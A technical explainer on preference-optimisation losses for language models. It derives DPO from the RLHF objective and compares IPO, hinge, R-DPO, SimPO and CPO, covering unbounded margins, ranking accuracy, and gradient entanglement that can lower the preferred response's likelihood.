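# Preference optimisation losses: widening the margin between preferred and rejected responses, and raising the likelihood of the preferred one

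## From preference pairs to direct preference optimisation

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and to answer as an assistant, to shift it towards the kind of answer people prefer. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. DPO spread quickly, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

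DPO minimises a loss, a number that is low when the model fits the data well. The DPO loss falls as the gap between the probabilities of the better and worse responses widens. Many later losses share that property, while others add a way to keep the better response itself probable. The reason for this addition is easier to understand after seeing what the probability of a response is and how the DPO loss is derived.

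### The probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always add up to one, so one token's probability can rise only if another's falls. The derivative of the softmax determines how much each logit changes. A training step that increases log p_i raises the logit of token i in proportion to 1 − p_i and lowers the logit of every other token j in proportion to p_j. In the example, a step that makes the third token more likely changes the three logits in proportion to −0.67, −0.24 and +0.91.

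The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all earlier tokens in view. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If π(y|x) stands for the probability that the model π gives the response, its log-probability is

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

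Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so a long response has a very low log-probability even when the model gives each token a fairly high probability. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a log-probability of 200 × (−0.693), or about −139, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The model will almost certainly never produce that exact text, and the same is true of nearly any other text of that length.

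A large drop in a response's log-probability on a training curve can reflect only a small change in each token's probability. If the log-probability of this response drops by 10, the response becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but when the drop is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token's probability falls only from 0.50 to about 0.48. If the drop is concentrated on one or two tokens, those tokens become far less likely.

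### Learning from examples and from comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use these log-probabilities. The developer collects prompts with example responses and trains the model to make the examples more probable. The loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), that is, the log-probability with its sign reversed:

L_SFT = −log π_θ(y|x)

averaged over the examples, where θ stands for the parameters of the model in training. Lambert notes that this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers leave the tokens of the prompt out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions.

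SFT requires a response good enough to imitate, and it provides no direct information about what makes a response bad. Comparing two responses provides some. In the set-up of Rafailov and colleagues, an SFT model generates two responses to each prompt and a human annotator picks one. This gives a preference pair, which consists of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (for "win" and "lose"). "Preferred" is relative, so both responses may be poor or both excellent.

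To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about how annotators make them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to the other depends on the two scores as follows:

P(y_w beats y_l) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

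Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

This simplifies how people choose. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, object that real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, when a different quality decides each comparison. Annotators also disagree with one another, and a single score per response cannot represent this disagreement. DPO inherits both weaknesses because its derivation starts from the same formula.

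The formula contains only the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt therefore doesn't change any predicted choice, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. Such comparisons can establish which of two responses is better and by how much, but not how good either one is.

### Reward minus a penalty for drifting away

RLHF uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that scores a response to a prompt, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Without a constraint on this second step, the language model can drift into text unlike the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

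To prevent this, the RLHF objective contains a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the SFT model:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbol E denotes the average over prompts and over responses that the model π itself generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

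KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the new model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. The penalty is largest where the new model often produces responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The number β sets the penalty's strength. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which limits how far it can change to increase reward.

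Reinforcement learning can optimise this objective, but the model has to generate fresh responses throughout training, the reward model has to score them, and there are many settings that can go wrong. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the form of the best model can be worked out without any of this.

### The optimum, and a loss without a reward model

The first half of the derivation predates DPO. Take a single prompt and write out the KL penalty. The objective becomes the average, over responses drawn from π, of r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns the problem into one of minimising the average of

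log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

This looks almost like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator does not add up to one over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Call its sum Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

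and the quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt. So π_opt is the solution: the best model under the RLHF objective takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by the exponential of its reward over β, and rescales the result so that it adds up to one.

A made-up case with three possible responses shows the effect.

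| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With real text nobody can compute this optimum directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ responses of 200 tokens.

The contribution of DPO was to read the formula backwards. Instead of asking which model is best for a given reward, one can ask for which reward a given model is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

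r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward constant is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. What remains is the probability of the annotator's choice, expressed entirely through the probabilities that two language models give to two responses. Replace the unknown optimum with the model in training, π_θ, take the negative logarithm as one would for a reward model, and the result is the DPO loss:

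L_DPO = −log σ( β · { log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] } )

averaged over the pairs. Each of the two logarithms is a log-ratio: the response's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The difference in the curly brackets, the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, is the margin. DPO thus treats β times the log-ratio as a reward, which explains the subtitle of the paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

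In theory, writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) does not restrict the preferences the method can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for every reward function there is one of this form that predicts exactly the same choices. The two differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, which cannot be inferred from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

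The loss uses four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under the model being trained and one for each under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its two log-probabilities in advance and store them. The developer doesn't have to train a reward model or generate responses during training.

The equivalence with RLHF is limited, however. The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty, which is reflected only in the factor β and the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. A model partway through training, or one trained on pairs that cover only a small part of what it might write, is not guaranteed to stay near the reference.

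### What a training step does

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters alters the loss fastest. For one pair, with m for the margin, the gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−βm) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

The optimiser moves against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign in front. The first term in the square brackets then points in the direction that makes the preferred response more likely, which is the same direction SFT on that response would take. The second term is subtracted, so it points in the direction that makes the rejected response less likely.

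The weight σ(−βm) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how wrong the model still is about the pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses a default β of 0.1. At that value, a margin of −20, where training has so far favoured the wrong response, gives a weight of 0.88. A margin of +20 gives 0.12, and the pair's influence on training keeps shrinking as the margin grows. The paper reports that a naive version without this weight can cause the language model to degenerate. The weight never reaches zero, so DPO always keeps some incentive to widen an already large margin.

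The remaining factor, β, scales the whole step and sets how large the margin must be before the weight becomes small. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 20 when β = 0.1, and at a margin of 4 when β = 0.5.

Both terms in the square brackets have the same coefficient, so each step adds a multiple of the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and subtracts the same multiple of the gradient of the rejected response's. The two log-probabilities may still change by different amounts, because both depend on the same parameters.

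At the start of training, the model is a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio and every pair's margin is zero. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the loss begins at −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693, whatever the data and β, and every pair has a weight of one half. Developers can use this value to check their code, since a first loss well away from 0.693 suggests that the two models differ or that the program has processed the text differently for each.

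The recipe assumes that the reference model generated the responses, but often it didn't, because many developers use public collections of pairs from other models. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the preferred responses and using the resulting model as the reference. This makes the preferred responses more likely before DPO begins.

### A fixed difference and two free probabilities

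From its starting value of 0.693 the loss can fall in several ways. The following cases all assume β = 0.1.

| Change in log-probability, preferred | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +20 | 0 | 20 | 0.127 |
| +10 | −10 | 20 | 0.127 |
| −30 | −50 | 20 | 0.127 |

The last three rows have the same loss, although in the last one the preferred response has become e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times less likely than it was. A drop that large is extreme, but Lambert writes that in practice both probabilities often decrease, the rejected one by more.

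The theory allows a preferred response to become less likely. In the example with three responses, an annotator would usually prefer B to A, yet at the exact optimum for β = 0.5 the probability of B drops from 0.30 to 0.16. This is correct, because C is better still and gains the probability that A and B lose. But a data set with only the pair of B and A contains no information about C. Cancelling Z(x) also removed the only quantity that would have fixed the level of each log-ratio, so the loss determines only the difference between them.

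## Losses that depend only on the margin

Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, adding the same amount c to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged:

(log-ratio of y_w + c) − (log-ratio of y_l + c) = log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l

Take a pair with reference log-probabilities of −100 for the preferred response and −105 for the rejected one, and let β be 0.1. Training could take the pair to any of these places:

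| Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Change, preferred | Change, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −95 | −110 | +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.313 |
| −120 | −135 | −20 | −30 | 10 | 0.313 |
| −85 | −100 | +15 | +5 | 10 | 0.313 |

At (−95, −110) the preferred response has become more likely and the rejected one less likely, which is what most people would expect of preference training. At (−120, −135) the preferred response is about 485 million (e²⁰) times less likely than before. At (−85, −100) both responses have become more likely, the rejected one by a factor of about 150.

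The gradient doesn't favour raising the preferred response's log-probability over lowering the rejected one's, because its two terms have equal weight. Which outcome a model reaches therefore depends on the network and the data. A log-probability can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero, though one at −100 still has a lot of room to rise.

### Certain labels and an unlimited margin

The DPO loss also lacks a stopping point on typical data. To see why, suppose that many annotators judge the same pair and a fraction p of them choose y_w. The average loss over their labels is

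−p · log σ(βm) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βm)

A wider margin m lowers the part that comes from annotators who chose y_w and raises the part that comes from those who chose y_l. The two effects balance where σ(βm) = p, which means

m = (1/β) · log [p/(1 − p)]

With β = 0.1 and 80% of annotators choosing y_w, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 14. If all of them choose y_w, the term that penalises a large margin disappears, and the loss keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows, without reaching it. When the margin m is large, the loss is close to e^(−βm), so at β = 0.1 it halves each time the margin grows by about 7.

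Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response is always preferred to another, the optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero. This holds for every value of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty meant to keep the model near the reference.

Most preference data show one response in each pair as always preferred, even when people disagree. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the great majority of data sets either use one rater per pair or publish only the majority verdict. A pair on which 80% of people would choose y_w is then recorded as if everyone agreed. Adding raters helps only slowly, because three independent raters would still all choose y_w about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

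RLHF has the same problem in theory, since a preference that is certain implies an infinite difference in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the reward model never reaches such values in practice, because developers regularise it and it underfits the labels. The resulting finite rewards keep the language model close to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. Developers can stop DPO training early, or they can use a loss that is minimised at a finite margin.

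### Losses that stop at a finite margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces the logistic curve with a squared distance from a target:

L_IPO = (m − 1/(2β))²

IPO maximises the probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed one, minus the usual KL penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which go to infinity as the probability approaches one. IPO's target margin of 1/(2β) comes from entering each comparison in both orders. The margin m should equal 1/β with the winner first and zero with the loser first, and the average of the two squared errors, [(m − 1/β)² + m²]/2, equals (m − 1/(2β))² plus a constant. Raheja and Pochhi give the target as 1/β, which amounts to a different convention for β.

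At β = 0.1 the target is 5. All three outcomes in the example have a margin of 10, so IPO would push the two log-ratios back towards each other. If annotators disagree, the best margin shrinks to (2p − 1)/(2β), and the contrast with DPO is largest near certainty:

| Share of annotators choosing y_w | Best margin under DPO, β = 0.1 | Best margin under IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
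| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no finite value | 5.0 |

A finite margin still doesn't determine the two probabilities. If both log-probabilities fall by about 100 and the margin is exactly 5, the IPO loss is zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that their loss has a unique minimum, but the proof assumes that the compared responses include everything the reference model could write. Because probabilities add up to one, the differences between all the responses then determine every probability. But a data set with two responses per prompt determines only one difference for each prompt.

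An older design stops more abruptly. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, wanted a cheaper substitute for RLHF that could also learn from comparisons collected for some other model. They took a ranking loss known as a hinge. Let g be the gap between the two log-probabilities under the model in training, log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x). The hinge is

L_hinge = max(0, δ − g)

The margin term in SLiC-HF pushes the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses apart with constant strength until the gap reaches δ, after which the term and its gradient are zero. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the term stops having an effect once the preferred response is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the rejected one. The full loss adds a second term that keeps a target response likely.

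The hinge loss doesn't use a reference model, so a pair's starting gap affects whether the loss trains on it. In the example, the gap is already 5 before training (−100 against −105), so the hinge with δ = 1 has zero gradient on this pair. DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, so every pair starts at zero and this one initially gets the same weight as any other. The survey by Raheja and Pochhi writes the hinge as max(0, 1 − βm), where m includes the reference model, so DPO, IPO and the hinge are all functions of m.

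### Losses that correct for length

Preferred responses tend to be longer than rejected ones, and a model can learn to write at length instead of writing well. R-DPO, a variant by Park and colleagues, aims to separate length from quality. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, give its formula as

L_R-DPO = −log σ( βm + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|) )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and α sets the strength of the correction. The added term is a fixed number for each pair. With α = 0.01 and a preferred response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, it equals +1, and the pair begins training with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. Length has already accounted for part of the annotator's choice, so the pair teaches the model less. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight begins at 0.73. The correction moves the DPO curve sideways without changing its shape, so on certain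 labels R-DPO has no finite stopping point.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

Meng and colleagues wanted the training score to match how the model generates text. Generation uses no reference model, and decoding methods roughly favour text with a high average log-probability. Leaving out the reference model also saves memory and computation. They divide by length because a sum of log-probabilities tends to be lower for longer responses, so training would have to inflate the probabilities of long texts to make a long preferred response outscore a short rejected one. When they removed the division, their models wrote longer and worse responses. The division also changes the size of the gradient for each response.

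γ is called the "target margin", but training does not stop there. When the preferred response's score exceeds the rejected one's by γ, the pair still has a weight of one half, and as the difference grows, the weight keeps falling but never reaches zero. So γ delays the decline, and when the labels are certain, SimPO keeps widening the margin just as DPO does. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. They found that increasing γ improves response quality at first and then harms it.

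If both responses in the running example have 100 tokens, then with β = 2 and γ = 1 the SimPO loss starts at 1.24 and equals 1.10 at all three outcomes, including the one where the preferred response has become 485 million times less likely. If the lengths differ, the loss stays the same when both log-probabilities change by the same amount per token, for instance when a 200-token response falls by 20 and a 100-token response by 10. SimPO also has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models, and the KL divergence they measured stayed low.

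### A lower loss and the wrong order

So far the question has been how the level of the two probabilities can move. The DPO loss also leaves open which of the two is larger. Write g_ref for the gap under the reference model. The margin is then the change in the gap since the start of training:

m = g − g_ref

The preferred response is more likely than the rejected one only if g is positive, so the margin must exceed any lead the rejected response had under the reference model. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −120 for the preferred response and −100 for the rejected one, and training moves them to −115 and −105. The margin is 10 and the loss is 0.313, as in the earlier example, and here the probability of the preferred response has even risen. The rejected response is still e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely than the preferred one.

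Chen and colleagues turned this into an exact threshold. The model ranks a pair correctly if and only if the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(−β · g_ref). With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.127 for a reference gap of −20 and 0.007 for a gap of −50. IPO can rank a pair wrongly even at zero loss. With a target of 5, this happens whenever the rejected response began with a lead of more than 5. The hinge loss and SimPO avoid this because they compare the two responses directly, though SimPO does so per token. Under either loss, the preferred response can come out ahead while both become much less likely.

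Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The accuracy that developers often track during DPO training instead counts every pair with a positive margin, so it would count the pair above as a success. Chen and colleagues tested openly available models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, on samples of 1,000 pairs from common preference data sets. Most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60%. On AlpacaFarm, a data set with several human ratings per pair, Zephyr ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total log-probability and 54% by average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues also found that, after DPO, only about half of the training pairs were ranked correctly by the per-token average.

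Response length explains part of the poor result on total log-probability, since a longer preferred response starts at a disadvantage, but it cannot explain scores of 53% or 54% per token. Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy that perfect training on the true preferences would give. For Zephyr, the median across values of β was 98% or 99%, and the models they tested fell short of their ideal accuracy by 19 to 59 percentage points. These ideal figures are generous because the calculation treats a unanimous panel of raters as a near-certain preference. At β = 0.1, a preference of 99% multiplies the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by about 10²⁰, which is enough to overturn almost any lead the rejected response had.

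In more direct training experiments, Chen and colleagues ran DPO three times each on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. The loss fell steadily, but when held-out loss was lowest in the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs that were already right. The models are small by present standards and the experiments used a single data set, but the threshold formula does not depend on model size.

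It is less clear how much this matters. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, because a model can get better at ranking the given pairs while its own answers get worse. They had GPT-4 judge how often a model's answers beat a baseline's. Early in training, this win rate rose together with ranking accuracy. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

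### Whether DPO and RLHF share an optimum

One possible reading of these results is that DPO aims at the wrong place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that the two methods are equivalent only under a condition that data often violate. Their starting point is the formula for the best model under RLHF. Applied to both responses in a pair, it gives

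g_opt = g_ref + Δr/β

where Δr is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than Δr/β, then g_opt is negative, and even the best RLHF model finds the rejected response more likely. Yang and colleagues hold that DPO's equivalence with RLHF tacitly rules this case out. Where it occurs, they say, RLHF settles at g_opt while DPO goes on widening the gap relative to the reference, so that the two optimise different objectives. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, they found that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition.

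The claim does not survive a check of where the DPO loss has its minimum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a fraction σ(Δr) of annotators choose y_w. With ample data the DPO loss is lowest where σ(βm) equals that fraction, so βm = Δr, and since m = g − g_ref,

g = g_ref + Δr/β

This is the RLHF optimum. The calculation doesn't depend on the sign of g. If the reward difference is 1, β is 0.1 and the reference gap is −20, then 73% of annotators choose y_w, but RLHF and DPO both end at a gap of −10, where the rejected response is still more likely than the preferred one.

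The error is in the half of the proof meant to show that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues start at the RLHF optimum, widen the margin slightly and show that the DPO loss falls, but they count only the labels that favour y_w. In the example above, widening the margin from 10 to 20 lowers the loss on those labels from 0.313 to 0.127, but raises it from 1.313 to 2.127 on the 27% of labels that favour y_l. The average loss therefore rises from 0.582 to 0.665. If ignoring the minority labels were valid, the same argument would refute the equivalence for every pair, including those that meet the condition. The paper's appendix also states that the optimum of standard DPO is g_ref + Δr/β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each prove that the two optima coincide under the Bradley-Terry model, and neither proof needs a condition on which response the reference favours.

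The 45.5% figure is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues report that Δr/β averages 0.20, which at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would then choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time. Either the labels are close to noise or the reward model's scores are not on the scale that the formula requires, in which case the figure is too high. The corrected figure would probably still be substantial, because the reference gaps have a standard deviation of 47, and even a correction of 10 would leave many pairs with the rejected response ahead.

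Part of the criticism is correct. With one label per pair, DPO pushes the margin up without limit, as Yang and colleagues describe, and it differs from an RLHF model trained on finite rewards. But this happens on every pair, whichever response the reference model favours.

A poor reference model makes DPO slow to correct pairs in which the rejected response is more likely than the preferred one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability 50 lower than the rejected one, and β is 0.1. By the time the two responses are equally likely, the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped to 0.007. Training can therefore end with a much lower loss while the rejected response is still more likely. When Yang and colleagues deliberately made reference models worse by fine-tuning them on rejected responses, many pairs stalled just before the preferred response became more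 likely. Chen and colleagues observed that DPO corrected only a small share of wrongly ordered pairs, which fits this account.

Finally, the optimum that DPO and RLHF share can itself favour the rejected response, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, including its flaws. Avoiding this requires a lower β, a better reference model or a different objective. Yang and colleagues change the objective, and their loss subtracts an offset for each pair, γ · [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)], from βm. For whole responses this correction is extreme. At a log-probability of −100 the reciprocal is about 3 × 10⁴³, so the weight would stay at one for any margin a model could reach. The offset is constant during training, so adding the same amount to both log-probabilities leaves this loss unchanged too.

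## Why the two probabilities rise or fall together

A loss that depends only on the margin doesn't determine the level of the two log-probabilities, but every training run still moves them. Both probabilities depend on the same parameters, and the preferred and rejected responses often share much of their wording, so a training step that makes one response less likely usually changes the probability of the other too. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) calculated the size of this effect for a single training step. They called it gradient entanglement, meaning that the change in each response's log-probability depends on the gradient of the other's.

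### The effect of one training step

The gradient of a log-probability is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter increases. Call the preferred response's gradient a and the rejected response's gradient b. One DPO step with learning rate η changes the parameters by

C · (a − b), where C = η · β · σ(−βm)

For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with this movement. To compute an inner product, one multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. This gives

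Δ log π_θ(y_w|x) ≈ C · (‖a‖² − a·b)

Δ log π_θ(y_l|x) ≈ C · (a·b − ‖b‖²)

where a·b is the inner product of the two gradients and ‖a‖² = a·a is the square of the norm of a, its overall size. The preferred response gains ‖a‖² from its own gradient and loses a·b because the same step moves the parameters against b. If a·b were zero, neither response would affect the other.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, C · ‖a − b‖², which is never negative. To this approximation, a DPO step cannot lower the preferred response and raise the rejected one. Three outcomes remain:

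| Preferred response | Rejected response | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| rises | falls | a·b is below both ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² |
| falls | falls further | a·b is above ‖a‖² and below ‖b‖² |
| rises further | rises | a·b is above ‖b‖² and below ‖a‖² |

The inner product cannot exceed both squared norms, because it is at most ‖a‖ · ‖b‖. Dividing it by that product gives the cosine similarity ρ, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Under DPO, the preferred response's probability falls if ρ is greater than ‖a‖/‖b‖, and the rejected response's probability rises if ρ is greater than ‖b‖/‖a‖. The two probabilities therefore rise or fall together only if the gradients point in similar directions and differ in size. If the norms are equal, the preferred response's probability rises and the rejected one's falls for any ρ below 1.

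Researchers call it likelihood displacement when the preferred response's log-probability falls while the preference loss also falls. Yuan and colleagues worry about it most when the preferred responses are worth imitating, such as correct solutions to maths problems or answers from a stronger model. A rise in both probabilities matters more in safety training, where the rejected response may be one the model should never give. Yuan and colleagues consider the ideal behaviour unclear in the original form of RLHF, where both responses came from models still in training.

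### What makes one gradient larger

A token's gradient is usually much larger when the model gives that token a low probability. For a token of probability p, the absolute logit changes given by the softmax derivative sum to 2(1 − p), a formula that *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) uses. The sum is 0.2 for a token of probability 0.9 and 1.8 for one of probability 0.1. *ConfPO* (2025) reports the same pattern for gradients over the model's parameters, which were consistently larger for low-probability tokens in both preferred and rejected responses.

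A rejected response made up of unlikely tokens will therefore tend to have the larger gradient, which makes the two probabilities more likely to fall together. Yuan and colleagues often observed a larger gradient norm for the rejected response. The usual training recipe should add to this imbalance. SFT on the preferred responses makes their tokens more likely, which shrinks their gradients, and DPO then makes the rejected tokens less likely, which increases theirs.

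Length can have the opposite effect. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and a longer response sums the gradients of more tokens, which can give it a larger gradient norm. If the preferred response has a gradient norm of 2, the rejected one has a norm of 1, and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.8, a DPO step changes their log-probabilities by +2.4 and +0.6 respectively (in units of C), so both rise.

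### The weight ratio and its good range

Every loss that depends on the two log-probabilities moves the parameters along the same two gradients, a and b. Losses differ only in the amounts. The movement is

η · (d_w · a − d_l · b)

where d_w is the rate at which the loss falls as the preferred log-probability rises, and d_l is the rate at which it falls as the rejected log-probability falls. The two changes become

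Δ log π_θ(y_w|x) ≈ η · (d_w · ‖a‖² − d_l · a·b)

Δ log π_θ(y_l|x) ≈ η · (d_w · a·b − d_l · ‖b‖²)

Yuan and colleagues derived these formulas for margin-based losses. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, applied them to a wider family and solved for the weight ratio d_w/d_l. When both weights and the cosine are positive, the preferred response rises (or stays level) and the rejected one falls (or stays level) if

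ρ · ‖b‖/‖a‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ) · ‖b‖/‖a‖

They call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both log-probabilities fall, and above it both rise. The upper end is 1/ρ² times the lower end, so the range spans a factor of 11 at a cosine of 0.3 but only 2% at 0.99. If the cosine is zero or negative, any positive ratio works. The ratio ‖b‖/‖a‖ leaves the most proportional room on either side. Yuan and colleagues had already proposed using this ratio, which amounts to dividing each gradient by its own norm.

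A model with two parameters is enough for an example. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (1.6, 1.2), so that the norms are 1 and 2 and the cosine is 0.8. DPO has a weight ratio of 1 and moves the parameters along a − b = (−0.6, −1.2). Only the first parameter affects the preferred response, and it decreases, because the rejected response depends on it even more strongly. The good range runs from 1.6 to 2.5. In units of η · d_l, the changes are:

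| Weight ratio | Change, preferred | Change, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| 2 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| 5 | +3.4 | +4.0 |

In the last row the rejected response rises faster than the preferred one, so the margin shrinks. Chen, Wu and colleagues say that the preferred response rises faster above the range, but in this example that is true only up to a ratio of 4. SFT on the preferred response alone, with no term to lower the rejected one, would raise the rejected response 1.6 times as much as the preferred one.

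Differentiating each loss gives the ratio. In the table, n_w and n_l are the token counts of the preferred and rejected responses, g is the gap between their log-probabilities without a reference model, and s is the factor between 0 and 1 that SimPO applies to the whole pair. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) removes the reference model from DPO and adds a likelihood term, −λ · log π_θ(y_w|x), that rewards raising the preferred response's probability.

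| Loss | d_w | d_l | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β · σ(−βm) | β · σ(−βm) | 1 |
| IPO, as published | 2 · (1/(2β) − m) | 2 · (1/(2β) − m) | 1 |
| SimPO | β · s/n_w | β · s/n_l | n_l/n_w |
| CPO | β · σ(−βg) + λ | β · σ(−βg) | 1 + λ/(β · σ(−βg)) |

R-DPO also has a ratio of 1, because its length correction changes the size of the step but not this ratio. The widely used TRL library implements IPO with log-probabilities averaged over tokens, which gives it SimPO's ratio. Results labelled "IPO" can therefore come from two losses with different dynamics.

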